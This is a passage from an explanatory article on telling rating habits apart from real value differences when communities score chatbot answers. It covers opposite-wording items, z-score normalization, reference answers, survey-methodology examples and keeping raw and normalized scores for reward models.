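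A small example shows how that can happen. *People’s political views, perceived social norms, and individualism shape their privacy concerns*, a survey of 4,260 people, measured tightness with statements such as "there are very clear expectations for how people should act in most situations". Another statement points the opposite way, saying that people have a great deal of freedom in deciding how to behave. Suppose people answer three statements of the first kind and one of the second, on a scale from 1 to 7, and a researcher converts each person's four answers to z-scores:

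| Respondent's view of the country | Three "tight" statements | One "loose" statement | "Tight" z-scores | "Loose" z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tight | 7 | 1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Slightly tight | 5 | 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Slightly loose | 3 | 5 | −0.58 | 1.73 |

The correction gives the first two respondents identical scores and puts the last two, who nearly agree, at opposite extremes. Standardizing over a broader questionnaire would reduce this effect, but each person's score would then depend on the other questions included.

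The critique recommends using items with opposite meanings instead. If someone's shift is the same for both wordings, and the statements are true opposites, the answers measured from the middle of the scale are

answer to the statement = shift + opinion

answer to its opposite = shift − opinion

When a community rates a statement and its opposite, half the sum of the two ratings, measured from the midpoint of the scale, is the shift, and half the difference is the opinion. Suppose a community rates its agreement with "chatbots should answer medical questions" at 2 out of 10 and with "chatbots should leave medical questions to doctors" at 8. Measured from the midpoint of 5, these are −3 and 3, so the shift is 0 and the opinion is −3. A community that answers 2 and 4 tends to disagree with both statements, so its shift is −2 and its opinion is only −1.

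Asking raters about the same answer in opposite wordings reveals a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, but not harshness. A strict rater gives a low score to "this answer is good" and a high score to "this answer is bad", just as a rater with ordinary standards would after reading a worse answer. The method also doesn't correct for stretch. True opposites are hard to write, because a person can sensibly agree both that an answer is helpful and that it might mislead someone, and readers sometimes miss a "not".

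The critique also suggests an alternative index that Uz published in 2015, which infers tightness from how little people within a country differ in their values and practices. A constant shift in everyone's ratings wouldn't affect those differences, but a population that favors the ends of the scale would look looser than one that favors the middle, even if its opinions were no more varied.

### Checks that separate habit from value

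No single check settles whether a community has a harsh rating habit or a real objection, but the two explanations predict different results:

| Check | Result expected from a rating habit | Result expected from a value difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | The community scores them lower too | It scores them as others do |
| Opposite wordings | It tends to agree, or disagree, with both | It accepts one and rejects the other |
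| A different response format | The difference shrinks or disappears | The difference remains |
| Behavior outside the rating scale | Members act as others do | Members act as their ratings suggest |
| Different kinds of items | The difference appears everywhere | The difference appears where the value matters |

Reference answers have to avoid the subject of the disagreement. If a developer calibrated the objectors with medical answers, the objectors would score them four points lower, even if the answers contained only verified facts. The developer would mistake this for a habit of rating harshly and add four points to all the objectors' ratings, wrongly raising their scores for cooking answers as well. But reference answers about cooking measure only how the community rates cooking, and, as in Ipsos's surveys, a pattern found on one subject may not hold for another.

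The topic check has the same limitation. If the objectors score only medical answers lower, a general habit of harshness cannot explain it, but they could still have a habit specific to medicine, for instance if they are doctors used to marking medical work strictly. A difference that appears on every topic can also be a difference in values, because some people object to chatbots altogether.

Changing the rating scale helps identify habits that depend on it. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a 1989 study by Hui and Triandis in which Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than white Americans did. The difference disappeared on a ten-point scale. If stronger opinions had caused the difference, it should have appeared on both scales.

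Evidence about behavior can show that what looks like a response habit is a real difference between groups. Psychologists sometimes measure the wish to look good with a "Lie" scale, which asks about minor faults that most people have. People who deny them all are probably exaggerating their virtues. Teenagers in Singapore scored far higher than British teenagers, partly because few admitted to dropping litter when there was no bin nearby. Van de Vijver and Tanzer attribute this to teenagers actually obeying the rules in a country with heavy fines for littering. If they are right, correcting the scores for dishonesty would have removed a real difference in conduct. Their explanation relies on what they know of Singaporean society, and a count of litter would have tested it more directly.

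A developer could check whether members who object to medical advice stop using the chatbot when it gives such advice, or choose a referral when the interface offers one. But continued use would not prove that the objection was only a rating habit, because someone without access to a doctor may ask a chatbot for advice while believing that it should not provide any.

### Keeping raw and normalized scores

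Developers can avoid committing to one explanation too early by keeping both the raw and the normalized scores. Centering the scores removes the objectors' average rating of 3 for medical answers, but developers who have kept the original averages and spreads can still restore the difference in a later check.

Comparing the two sets also shows where normalization changes the outcome. The table returns to the medical answers and the referral, with z-scores calculated within each community over these four items:

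| | Others | Objectors | Raw average | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best medical answer | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| Middle medical answer | 7 | 3 | 5.0 | −0.05 |
| Worst medical answer | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | −0.72 |
| Referral to a doctor | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.15 |

The referral wins on raw scores, but the best medical answer wins on z-scores. The objectors' scores are about twice as spread out as the others', and z-scores remove that difference. Because both communities have the same rating habits in this example, the wider spread reflects strong feeling about the referral, and z-scores give that objection less weight. If Raj is right that stretches on PRISM vary mostly because of values, that is an argument against equalizing them there.

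A single measure of overall agreement between the two sets can hide such reversals. When Bratt followed political trust within countries over time, simple averages and adjusted scores correlated above 0.98 in most countries but only at 0.786 in Belgium. A useful report would list the pairs of outputs whose order changes, by topic and community, with the number of ratings behind each result. Many changes among nearly tied answers may be noise, but a cluster of changes on medical questions needs investigation.

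Even if a developer keeps both sets, a reward model usually needs one target, so somebody must still choose, and a developer who sees both results first can pick the more convenient one. Choosing a default in advance and publishing any exceptions would limit this. The two signals can also agree and both be wrong, for example if neither corrects for exposure or if all the candidate answers give medical advice. Reporting reversals is therefore most useful for deciding what to ask next. In the medical example, the developer could ask both communities directly whether a chatbot should answer such questions, and how much it matters to them.
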